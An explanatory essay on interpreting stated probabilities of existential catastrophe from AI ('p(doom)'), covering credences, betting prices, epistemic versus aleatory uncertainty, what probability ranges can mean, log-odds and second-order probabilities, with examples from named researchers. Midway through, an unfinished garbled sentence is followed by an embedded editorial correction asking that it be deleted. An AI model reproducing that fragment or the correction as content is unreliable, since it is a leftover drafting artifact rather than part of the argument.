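# Hedging and higher-order uncertainty in stated probabilities of existential risk

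## What a stated probability of existential risk says

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who study or worry about such events often put a probability on them. When the cause is artificial intelligence, the number is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Speakers usually add a hedge, which is anything that shows how unsure they are of their estimate. Some give a range, some offer two figures, and many say they are guessing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as the economist Harford reports in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

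The oldest known use of "p(doom)" is a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, in which the programmer Tim Tyler, a skeptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it. The term circulated mainly among the forum's readers and AI researchers until 2023, when it spread to the press after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and public warnings from Hinton and others. It reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Almost nobody would board an airplane with those odds of crashing, but inside a lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction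 debate breaks containment* (2026), such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

### Credences, bets and decisions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts of probability: the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim, a particular person's degree of confidence in a claim, and a physical feature of a system that exists whatever anyone thinks, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. A p(doom) is the second kind, a degree of confidence, or credence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives 20% is 20% confident that catastrophe will happen, which is different from being 20% confident that it is inevitable. The figure is also not the fraction of similar cases in which doom has followed, as the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out.

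A stated probability of human extinction cannot be a frequency. On the simplest frequency view, the probability of an event is the share of actual cases in which it occurred, so a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Human extinction is a single case because it has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to record it. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that frequencies don't apply to single cases and held that the "probability of death" of one person has no meaning. Anyone who states a p(doom) has to reject his view, because they are assigning a probability to a single event.

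In the classic account, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a credence gets its content from a betting price rather than a tally. A person's credence in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit of utility (a measure of how much the person values an outcome) if the event happens and nothing if it does not. This definition is awkward for the end of the world, because the winner would probably have no use for the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual repair is to ask which price the person regards as fair, whether or not they would ever bet.

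Prices also show why a person's credences have to fit together. Suppose someone puts 15% on a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% on a takeover by systems that those AIs build later, but only 20% on a takeover by either route. At her own prices, she will buy the two separate bets for a total of 22 cents and sell the combined bet for 20. Whatever happens, the payoffs cancel and she loses two cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose credences obey the rules of probability is safe from it. Those rules only test consistency, so credences that obey them can still be wildly wrong about the world.

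Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of this theory in the 1920s, observed that in a sense every decision is a bet. The standard rule for choosing is to maximize expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation uses only the change in probability, so the answer is the same whether the risk falls from 2% to 1.9% or from 50% to 49.9%. Other decisions, such as whether to build a dangerous system at all, depend on the level of the risk, so the difference between 2% and 50% matters a good deal.

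### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses the example of a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Analysts may not know how often it does so, which is epistemic uncertainty that experiments can reduce. Even with a good estimate of the rate, whether a false alarm will come on a given day is random. Research before a decision may help with lack of knowledge, but reducing the detector's randomness requires a more reliable detector. Research doesn't always make people more certain, because it can uncover sources of doubt that nobody had noticed.

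The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. A committee on earthquake hazards, whose report a National Academies panel reviewed, conceded that leading thinkers, including de Finetti, recognize only one kind of uncertainty, the kind that comes from not knowing. A coin that has been tossed, caught and kept covered illustrates their view well. It has already landed one way or the other, and Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* describes the 50% that an observer still assigns to heads as a fact about the observer.

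Existential risk from AI looks much more like the covered coin than like the next toss. The most severe catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past events from which to calculate a rate, as Seth Baum notes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. People have made estimates anyway, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Some of the uncertainty is due to real chance, such as who holds office at a critical moment. But forecasters mostly disagree about questions that have answers nobody yet knows, such as how hard it is to make a very capable system pursue the aims its builders intended, or whether a model that learned to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones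 honestly.

Simply waiting does little to settle them. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the LessWrong model of *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*

[Correction: delete the unfinished sentence directly above, which I garbled. The paragraph should continue as follows.]

According to the essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, another year without disaster is equally consistent with a model that predicts survival and one that predicts catastrophe, so it gives no reason to favor either. This is true if the pessimistic model predicts that the disaster will come later. A model with a constant 2% annual risk does become less likely relative to a model with no risk, but slowly. After ten years without disaster, its odds are 82% of what they were. Other evidence, such as experiments on how AI systems behave,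 can shift the odds more if the two models predict different results.

Ordinary language blurs the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) associate words like "sure" and "confident" with the epistemic kind, and "chance" and "probability" with the aleatory kind. A researcher who speaks of a 10% chance of extinction is therefore describing a lack of knowledge with a word associated with random events.

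### Outcome, period and condition

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that many experts make predictions too vague to hold them to. According to Harford, Tetlock addressed this by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. A bare p(doom) has neither, and it often omits the condition it depends on. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the questions the term can stand for: whether AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, whether it does so within 80 to 200 years, and whether people die shortly after human-level AI, or superintelligence, arrives, if it does.

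The period a forecast covers can alone change the figure tenfold. Harford cites a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The period can also change when a forecast is retold. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gives the same figure as the chance of destruction "by 2030". If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% over the first four, while 10% over four years would mean about 23% over ten.

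The outcomes people mean vary just as much. Gowers states that he means extinction only. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. The clearest demonstration of how much this matters is from April 2023, when Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, answered several versions of the question at once. By "powerful AI" he meant AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete.

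| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% additional extinction, 15% other ways |

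Christiano's probabilities add up, so nobody could make a Dutch book against him here, but his "p(doom)" could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome counts as doom. He lists takeover and death separately because he thinks humans could well survive a takeover but lose control of their future. Even this careful list is imprecise in places. When readers questioned him, Christiano said that he had treated the death of most humans as roughly equivalent to extinction. He also said that he had not separated takeover within ten years from takeover at any time, because he expected nearly all of the risk to fall within the ten years.

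The conditions attached to a stated probability are the easiest part of it to overlook. Suppose a person thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by some date, thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance if it does, and sees no danger otherwise. Their unconditional probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, but they could honestly quote either 50% or 20%. Christiano's 22% is conditional on people making realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He would say about 50% if people made no effort at all, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a fully coherent situation.

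One of Christiano's readers had put the risk at 95% or more if governance of AI was absent or mostly ineffective, and Christiano took the gap between 95% and 50% as a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% instead assumed that whatever people tried had turned out to be insufficient. The gap therefore came partly from different opinions about how hard the problem is and partly from estimating the risk under different assumptions.

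### Two sources of a range

A wide probability range can reflect ambiguity about the question, uncertainty about the answer, or both. A speaker who puts the risk from AI at 10–50% may firmly hold Christiano's numbers and be covering several outcomes, from death in a takeover to any irreversible loss. Or she may have one exact question in mind and be unable to settle on an answer. A listener can't tell which from the range alone, but can find out by asking her to specify the outcome, date and conditions, and then asking for her estimate again. Any part of the range that disappears came from ambiguity in the question, which can be removed without research into AI.

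A single probability of existential risk can mislead when the event and time frame are left unstated. Two people who both say 20% may disagree sharply if one means extinction by 2036 and the other means any loss of control this century. People who say 11% and 46% may hold the same views about the risk but be estimating different outcomes or periods.

Suppose a speaker removes the ambiguity by saying there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction before the end of 2036, given whatever precautions people actually take. In saying this, she already admits that she does not know whether it will happen. She can use the 10% to set a fair price for a bet or to calculate expected value. If she now adds that she is very unsure of the 10%, or that it might be anywhere from 2% to 40%, what further uncertainty is she expressing?

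## What a range around the number can mean

In a 2011 interview Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave two ranges. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Asked about the consequences of badly made AI, he put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Human-level AI will arrive in a particular year, if it arrives at all, and the first range describes when Legg expected that year to be. The second range is harder to interpret, because neither human extinction nor survival would show whether 5% or 50% was the right figure.

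The range in a statement such as "my probability of extinction from AI this century is 10–90%" could mean at least seven things, none of which is an estimate of a quantity that somebody will eventually measure. A listener who picks the wrong one can badly misjudge what the speaker believes.

### Seven readings

She may just be giving a rough answer. Perhaps she has never tried to settle on a number, or her estimate keeps changing when she tries. The blogger Scott Alexander admits in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) that he goes "back and forth more than I can really justify", but says that if forced he would put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 33%. Someone who wavered in the same way but disliked false precision might say 20–50% simply as a rough estimate.

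A range can also collect the results of several models. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) with various groups of similar cases, and used each group to estimate how much control such AI would gain over the resources that humans control now. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with a mean of roughly 16–26%. Each end of this kind of range depends on particular assumptions. Someone who is willing to weight each set of assumptions can combine the results into one probability, so a person can have both a range across models and a point estimate.

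A range can also mean that the speaker has one figure today and is forecasting how it will change. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This most naturally means that he could imagine evidence or arguments taking him below 10%, but could hardly imagine any taking him below 1%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that Karnofsky had given only a lower bound, and saw this as part of a habit of understating such probabilities in public. The objection is partly fair, since "at least 10%" is equally true of someone whose estimate is 12% and someone whose estimate is 70%.

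Some people deny that they have a single figure. They think the evidence allows every number from 10% to 90% and favors none of them, so thinking harder about their own opinions would not produce a better answer. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it as a set of probabilities. Offered a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens, a person with this credence would buy it for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than 90 cents, but may refuse to do either at prices in between.

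Two further readings concern other people's opinions. The speaker may have her own number and use the range to show which others she considers reasonable. One writer on LessWrong who settled on a 20% chance of AI doom by 2100 added that 10% and 30% were both defensible, and that 5% increasingly was not. Or she may be reporting what experts think. Karnofsky observed that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its builders did not intend, ran from about 1% to about 99%. That range describes the debate and leaves his own credence unstated. It isn't always clear which reading a speaker intends. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, drew on interviews with seven people in the field to write that "we estimate" a 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years. Those bounds could be the lowest and highest answers he heard,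 or his own uncertainty after hearing them.

Finally, the ends of the range may be answers to different questions. Paul Christiano estimated several outcomes separately in April 2023, and he did much the same in a podcast interview that month. Fortune (2023) reported that he spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which most humans die. A listener who merged the two would think his p(doom) was 10–50%, although he had not expressed that much uncertainty about either outcome.

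A follow-up question can usually separate these readings.

| What the range may be | Question to ask | An answer that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A rough or unsteady answer | "If you had to give one number, what would it be today, and what would it have been last week?" | "About 40%, but last week I might have said 25%." |
| A spread over models or scenarios | "What would have to be true for 10% to be right, and how likely is that?" | A list of assumptions, with a weight on each |
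| A forecast of her later credence | "What would narrow it?" | "If the next safety experiments fail, I'll go to 80%." |
| A set of credences | "At what odds would you bet?" | "I'd buy under 10 cents and sell over 90. In between I have no price." |
| The views she finds reasonable | "What would you say to somebody at 5%?" | "That they're overconfident. I'm at 35% myself." |
| The spread of expert opinion | "Whose estimates are these?" | Names, or a survey |
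| Answers to different questions | "10% of what, and 90% of what?" | "10% for extinction, 90% for some lasting damage." |

The question about odds is the most useful one to ask first. If she names a single fair price, she has a point estimate, and the range described something other than her own estimate. Two people who both say 10–90% might name 15 cents and 85 cents, so the same range can conceal a large disagreement. Her price could even fall outside her range if she was reporting expert opinion and thinks the experts are wrong.

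A range can also have more than one of these meanings. Someone may run three models, feel unsure how to weight them and expect to learn more next year. The questions are still useful then, because the answers show how much of the range's width comes from each source.

### What the speakers actually said

Two of the best-known ranges for AI risk, both 10–90%, come from Karnofsky and from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who was then at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. The two ranges have little in common in their original contexts, though they look like the same opinion.

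Karnofsky's range comes from an August 2022 essay on how developers might align transformative AI if it came very soon. He calls this approach "nearcasting", which means asking what would happen if such AI arrived in a world much like today's, because that is easier to picture than a distant future. Even under this assumption, he found the question of whether civilization would survive "far from easy". He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone "highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen", by which he meant anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. The range therefore marks the views he thought a reasonable person could hold, and it is consistent with his own credence being 20% or 80%. It also covers only takeover, and only in the near future he had assumed.

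Leike's range came from Wiblin, who asked him for his p(doom) on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023. Leike said he didn't think the question was useful, because any number he gave would reflect his mood that day more than anything about the world. He added that an accurate probability would have to account for a very large number of possible futures, and that he would rather ask how much people could improve their chances. Wiblin then gave his own guess, more than 10% and less than 90%. He said the risk was high enough to make reducing it incredibly important and low enough to leave hope, and that his day-to-day decisions would hardly change anywhere within that range. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range.

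Leike accepted a rough answer that was good enough for the decisions he faced. His remark about mood fits this, because moods are a reason to distrust the second digit of an estimate and have no bearing on whether the evidence supports 15% and 85% equally. The range also leaves out what he said elsewhere in the conversation, where he described himself as optimistic and thought his team's approach to alignment was "pretty likely going to work". If Wiblin had asked for a price, Leike might well have named one in the lower half of the range. People who follow the debate have since nicknamed the range "the Leike Zone", for estimates that all call for much the same response.

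Whether 10% and 90% lead to the same choice depends on the decision. Someone choosing between research on AI safety and an unrelated career may well make the same choice at either probability. A government deciding whether to permit a dangerous system might choose differently if it would accept a 10% risk for a large enough benefit. Wiblin claimed only that his own decisions would stay the same, which is plausible.

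Published lists give 5–50% for both Legg and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, but their ranges are wide for different reasons. Legg began by saying that the answer depended "a lot" on definitions, because he thought humans would probably die out eventually and technology would probably play some part in it. He then chose one definition, extinction within about a year of human-level AI. The interviewer had also asked him to assume that somebody built the AI badly, which excludes futures in which developers get it right. Legg still answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", because he didn't know the answer, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Aaronson gave his range in an October 2026 interview and said that it depended on the definition of doom. His broadest definition included all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes. His range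 would probably be much narrower if he chose a single definition, as Legg did.

Aaronson's range also shows how hard it is to tell from two published figures whether someone has changed their mind. Alexander's March 2023 list gives Aaronson's estimate as 2%. Around the same time, Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* why he was "still not fully on board" with the standard story of AI doom. AI has become far more capable since then, and he may well have become more worried. But 2% and 5–50% could also be answers to narrower and broader versions of the question, so we can't tell from the numbers alone how much of the increase is real.

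The same problem arises with Dario Amodei, who used to give a 10–25% chance of catastrophe and in September 2025 told a journalist 25%. If the earlier range was a spread over scenarios, with every value in it equally likely, his average was 17.5%, and 25% is a considerable increase. If the range was only a rough answer, he may have quoted its upper end without changing his view. Or "really, really badly", the outcome he named in 2025, may cover more than the catastrophe he had in mind before. Journalists have treated the two versions as interchangeable. On September 9, 2026, Axios gave the range in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and the single figure in another article.

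A speaker can drop the range without having become surer. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, put his p(doom) at 50% in October 2026, conditional on somebody creating artificial superintelligence. The figure expresses his personal uncertainty. A person can arrive at 50% after weighing a great deal of conflicting evidence or because they have no idea. When a speaker gives no range, asking "What would move it?" serves the same purpose as asking "What would narrow it?" about a range.

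### Odds, log-odds and a row of nines

One much-copied online table lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, with a p(doom) of 99.9%–99.999999%. Across that range, humanity's chance of surviving varies by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million, even though the range covers only a tenth of a percentage point and looks like the most precise estimate in the table.

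Odds make such differences visible. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p), so 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, 90% gives 9 to 1, and 10% gives 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, new odds equal old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it is not. Going from 10% to 90% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81, while going from 99.9% to 99.999999% takes a ratio of about 100,000.

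Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds, so equal distances on this scale correspond to equal amounts of evidence. In base 10, even odds are 0, odds of 10 to 1 are 1, and odds of 1 to 10 are −1.

| Range | Width in percentage points | Odds of catastrophe | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 10–25% | 15 | 1:9 to 1:3 | 0.5 |
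| Legg and Aaronson, 5–50% | 45 | 1:19 to 1:1 | 1.3 |
| Leike, 10–90% | 80 | 1:9 to 9:1 | 1.9 |
| Yampolskiy, 99.9–99.999999% | 0.1 | 999:1 to 99,999,999:1 | 5.0 |
| Mann, 0–10% | 10 | 0 to 1:9 | infinite |

The last row gives the published estimate of Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which was 0–10% in July 2025. Taken literally, the zero would mean that no evidence could convince him there was any risk, because zero odds stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. He probably meant "at most 10%". Asking whether he would go as low as one in a million would show how seriously to take the lower end.

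Which scale is better depends on the purpose. Log-odds measure how much evidence separates two opinions. Percentage points measure what a change in risk is worth, and by Gowers's calculation even a tenth of a point corresponds to about eight million lives in expectation. The difference between Yampolskiy's two figures doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to build superintelligence, because either risk is high enough to rule it out. It matters a great deal to someone considering a project that might double humanity's chance of survival. Doubling a 1 in 1,000 chance saves about eight million lives in expectation, while doubling a 1 in 100 million chance saves about 80.

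Yampolskiy does not seem to have meant the range literally. He wrote that he was "at 99.999999%" in March 2024, and by June Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* (2024) gave his figure as 99.9%. If both figures were exact, the chance of survival he gave humanity had risen by a factor of 100,000 in three months. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a podcast interview, the host asked whether his 99.99% was missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," he answered. He kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his own, and he thought each of them logically required another nine.

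The arithmetic supports that only under strong assumptions. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 in 1,000, and someone points out a new, independent danger. If that danger has a 90% chance of killing everyone, survival falls to 1 in 10,000, and the probability of doom gains a nine, going from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the danger has a 10% chance, the probability of doom rises only to 99.91%. Each reason Yampolskiy heard would therefore have to be nearly sufficient by itself. Most arguments for AI doom are also not independent, because they share premises such as the arrival of superintelligence.

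Yampolskiy's own doubts also limit how close to 100% his estimate can be. When the host of Digital Disruption asked why he did not say 100%, he said there might be a mistake in his argument that controlling superintelligence is impossible. Suppose humanity would have an even chance of surviving if there were such a mistake. A p(doom) of 99.9% would then allow at most a 1 in 500 chance of a mistake, and a p(doom) of 99.999999% at most 1 in 50 million. Few arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much trust. He also mentioned a small chance that people would decide to build only specialized AI tools. If he thought there was even a 1% chance that they would do so and survive, his p(doom) could be no higher than 99%.

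The nines are best read as a rough way of saying "almost certain, and I see no reason for hope". Asking him for odds would test this. The bet could be settled if he were paid now and owed money only if humanity survived. At 99.9%, he should think it fair to take a dollar now and pay out $1,000 if humanity is still here in a century. At 99.999999%, he should be equally content to pay out $100 million.

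### From a remark to a row in a table

Yampolskiy is more careful about the question than the headlines suggest. When Lex Fridman asked him for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilization, he first asked "What's the timeframe?", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Fridman proposed a hundred years. Business Insider's headline gave the 99.9% figure without that timeframe. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* compared his figure directly with Elon Musk's 10–20%, as though both men had answered the same question.

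Tables omit even more, because a column of percentages leaves little room for anything else. The online table that joined Yampolskiy's separate figures into a range has also given Karnofsky two different entries. An older version listed him at 50%, the number in Alexander's list, where Alexander had noted that it answered "a somewhat related question". The current version lists 10–90%, the bounds from the nearcasting essay. The table's dates can also mislead. Legg's 2011 answer is dated May 23, 2025, the day someone looked the interview up, so a judgment made before modern language models existed appears recent. Amodei's older range has the date on which he gave the single figure. The table gives the date July 12, 2023 to both Leike's range and Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023), an article that an aggregator places almost five months later.

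The table's notes preserve many qualifications, including Karnofsky's full sentence, Irving's condition and Aaronson's remark about definitions, and Hinton's row has two labeled numbers. But to a reader who looks only at the column of numbers, Karnofsky and Leike appear to agree, and Irving's conditional 50% sits beside figures given without any assumption about superintelligence.

A ranking distorts ranges in another way, because it gives everyone a single position. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, sorts its entries from highest to lowest. Its *List of p(doom) values* warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult". The list still places Leike between Emad Mostaque and Christiano, both of whom other lists put at 50%, which in effect treats the midpoint of his range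 as the number he declined to choose.

A ranking can be very misleading even when every number in it is accurate. On PauseAI's list, the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives doom 40%, and according to a note there, the other 60% consists largely of "we can pause". Irving's 50% assumes that superintelligence gets built, so Irving looks more worried than Meindertsma on a ranked list. But suppose that 50 of Meindertsma's 60 points are futures in which a pause prevents superintelligence and humanity survives, and that doom comes only if there is no pause. Doom would then account for 40 of the remaining 50 points, so his probability of catastrophe if superintelligence gets built would be 80%.

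## Probabilities about probabilities

People can calculate with a range once the speaker attaches weights to the numbers inside it. Suppose someone asks a researcher for the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century. She answers that the risk is either 1% or 39%, depending on whether making advanced AI safe turns out to be fairly easy or very hard, and that she finds the two equally likely. She has given a second-order probability, which is a probability that some other probability has a particular value. The inner probabilities are 1% and 39%, and each has an outer probability of 50%.

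### How two levels collapse into one

The law of total probability turns her answer into a single number. It applies whenever a list of cases covers every possibility and no two cases overlap. Multiply the probability of each case by the probability of the event in that case, then add the results:

P(extinction) = P(easy) × P(extinction if easy) + P(hard) × P(extinction if hard) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.20

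Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit her description, 500 would be easy and 500 hard. Extinction would occur in 5 of the easy worlds and 195 of the hard ones, for a total of 200 in 1,000, or 20%. For any number of cases, the overall probability is the average of the inner probabilities, each weighted by its outer probability. If she spreads her weight smoothly over all values between 0 and 1, with density f(p), this average becomes the integral ∫ p f(p) dp, the mean of the distribution.

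Her credence in extinction is therefore 20%, and she should accept the same bets on it as a colleague who simply says 20%. A ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens is worth 1 cent in the easy world and 39 cents in the hard one, so it is worth 20 cents to someone who doesn't know which world she is in. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes the same point about lotteries in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* In a two-stage lottery, a draw from an urn sets the probability of an event, and a second draw determines whether it happens. A rational person would bet the same way on a single event whether she believed in this lottery or in a one-stage lottery with the same average probability.

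The calculation assumes that 39% is the credence she would hold if she learned that she was in the hard world. Philosophers call the general form of this assumption Miller's principle, which is that someone who learns that the probability of an event is r should have credence r in the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* gives a version for finite sets of possible worlds. Suppose instead that the 39% is the output of a computer model that she thinks overestimates the danger, and that she would settle on 25% after seeing it. Her credence is then the average of 1% and 25%, which is 13%.

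### What the inner probability is a probability of

The easiest case is an objective chance, such as a coin's bias. Someone who is unsure whether a coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time can find out by tossing it many times. Such a chance requires a fairly stable random process, which is hard to find behind human extinction from AI, where most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

One objection to second-order estimates of AI risk is that, if there are no objective chances for the inner probabilities to describe, everything the researcher knows about easy and hard worlds is just more evidence about extinction. On this view, she should average the inner probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each world is, and report only the result, 20%.

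The example of a house with suspect wiring shows the limits of this objection. A buyer hears that a careless electrician wired some of the houses on her street. She thinks that a house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire in any year, and that any other house has a 1% chance. If the probability that he wired hers is 9 in 49, or about 18%, her credence in a fire next year is exactly 10%. The example doesn't require a belief in objective chances, because the 50% and the 1% are her credences in a fire given an ordinary fact about who did the wiring. She can look that fact up, and then either replace the wiring or stop paying for expensive insurance. Even if she doesn't look it up, a fire in the first year would raise her credence in another the next year, with the same wiring, from 10% to about 46%.

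The objection is therefore correct about the credence in a single fire or a single extinction, but the inner probabilities still have a clear meaning whenever the speaker can name the fact that separates them. If she can't, they may have none. Even odds between a 1% risk and a 99% risk give a credence of 50%, and so do even odds between 27% and 73%. A listener who hears only the numbers may reasonably wonder how the two cases differ.

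The inner probability can also be a model's output. Freitas Groff's comparisons of advanced AI with other cases, for example, gave figures from 5% to 60%. Weighting such figures makes sense if each weight is the probability that the model's assumptions hold, but some weight must then go to the possibility that every model is wrong. If the researcher gives 45% to a model with an output of 1%, 45% to one with an output of 39%, and 10% to neither, she still has to estimate how likely extinction is if both models are wrong. If her estimate is 50%, her overall credence is 23%.

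A probability about a probability is harder to interpret when the inner one is the speaker's own credence. Pearl notes that if a credence is a person's state of certainty, she has only one at a time, and it is unclear what a state of certainty about a state of certainty would be. If she knew her own mind perfectly, she would give one value a probability of 1 and all the others 0. But people don't always know how strongly they believe something, and Pearl suggests treating an estimate as the outcome of a mental procedure, so that one can ask how likely the procedure is to produce 39%. Jan Leike's remark that his number would reflect his mood that day describes a distribution of this kind. Miller's principle fails for such a distribution, since learning that a gloomy mood had produced 39% would be a poor reason to believe 39%.

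A speaker who doubts her own reasoning may have in mind the credence of an ideal reasoner who has the same evidence and makes no mistakes with it. Miller's principle is plausible here, because anyone who learned the ideal reasoner's credence would have good reason to adopt it. However, the reasoner's evidence must be limited. If the reasoner knew everything, its credence in extinction would be 0 or 1, and everyone with a credence of 20% would have the same second-order distribution, with 20% of the weight on 1 and 80% on 0.

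### Savage's objection and the replies

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) rejected second-order probabilities, although he saw why people want them. His example is a person who thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads in five tosses is more probable than heads on the first two. These opinions conflict, because the first implies that the probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32. Most people would drop the second opinion because they feel surer of the first. Savage complained that his theory could not represent this difference between "sure" and "unsure" opinions.

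Savage thought that using second-order probabilities to represent uncertainty about a probability met "insurmountable" difficulties. He credited one of them to the statistician Max Woodbury. If the probability of an event is itself uncertain, it has an average, and that average serves the same purpose as the original single probability, so Savage concluded that "nothing would have been accomplished". He also argued that someone who is unsure of her probabilities will usually be unsure of her second-order probabilities too, which calls for a third order, and so on without end. Woodbury's argument would still apply to an endless hierarchy, because the averages would presumably approach a limit, which would again be a single probability.

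The researcher's estimate shows both difficulties. Suppose she isn't sure that the hard world should have a weight of 50%, and gives even odds to 30% and 70%. Her credence in extinction would be 12.4% with a weight of 30% and 27.6% with a weight of 70%, and the average is still 20%. If she added a further level of doubt about those even odds, and it was symmetrical too, she would get 20% again.

Woodbury's argument proves that a second-order distribution cannot change the credence it averages to, but the distribution may still contain other information, and most of the replies to Savage rely on this possibility. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended higher-order degrees of belief in a 1980 essay, arguing that a person's degree of belief is itself a fact about which people can be uncertain. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) argued that the rule for adding probabilities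 is less problematic for probabilities of probabilities than for ordinary ones. He also derived a condition on how a consistent person expects her credence to change over time.

The logician Haim Gaifman built a formal theory in which the inner probability belongs to an "expert", meaning any source whose probability a person would adopt on learning it. Miller's principle is then true by definition, so the person's own credence is the average of the expert's possible answers, as Woodbury said. The spread of those answers is still useful because it shows how far the expert's answer could move her credence. If she is certain that the expert would say 20%, her credence is already 20% and asking would not change it.

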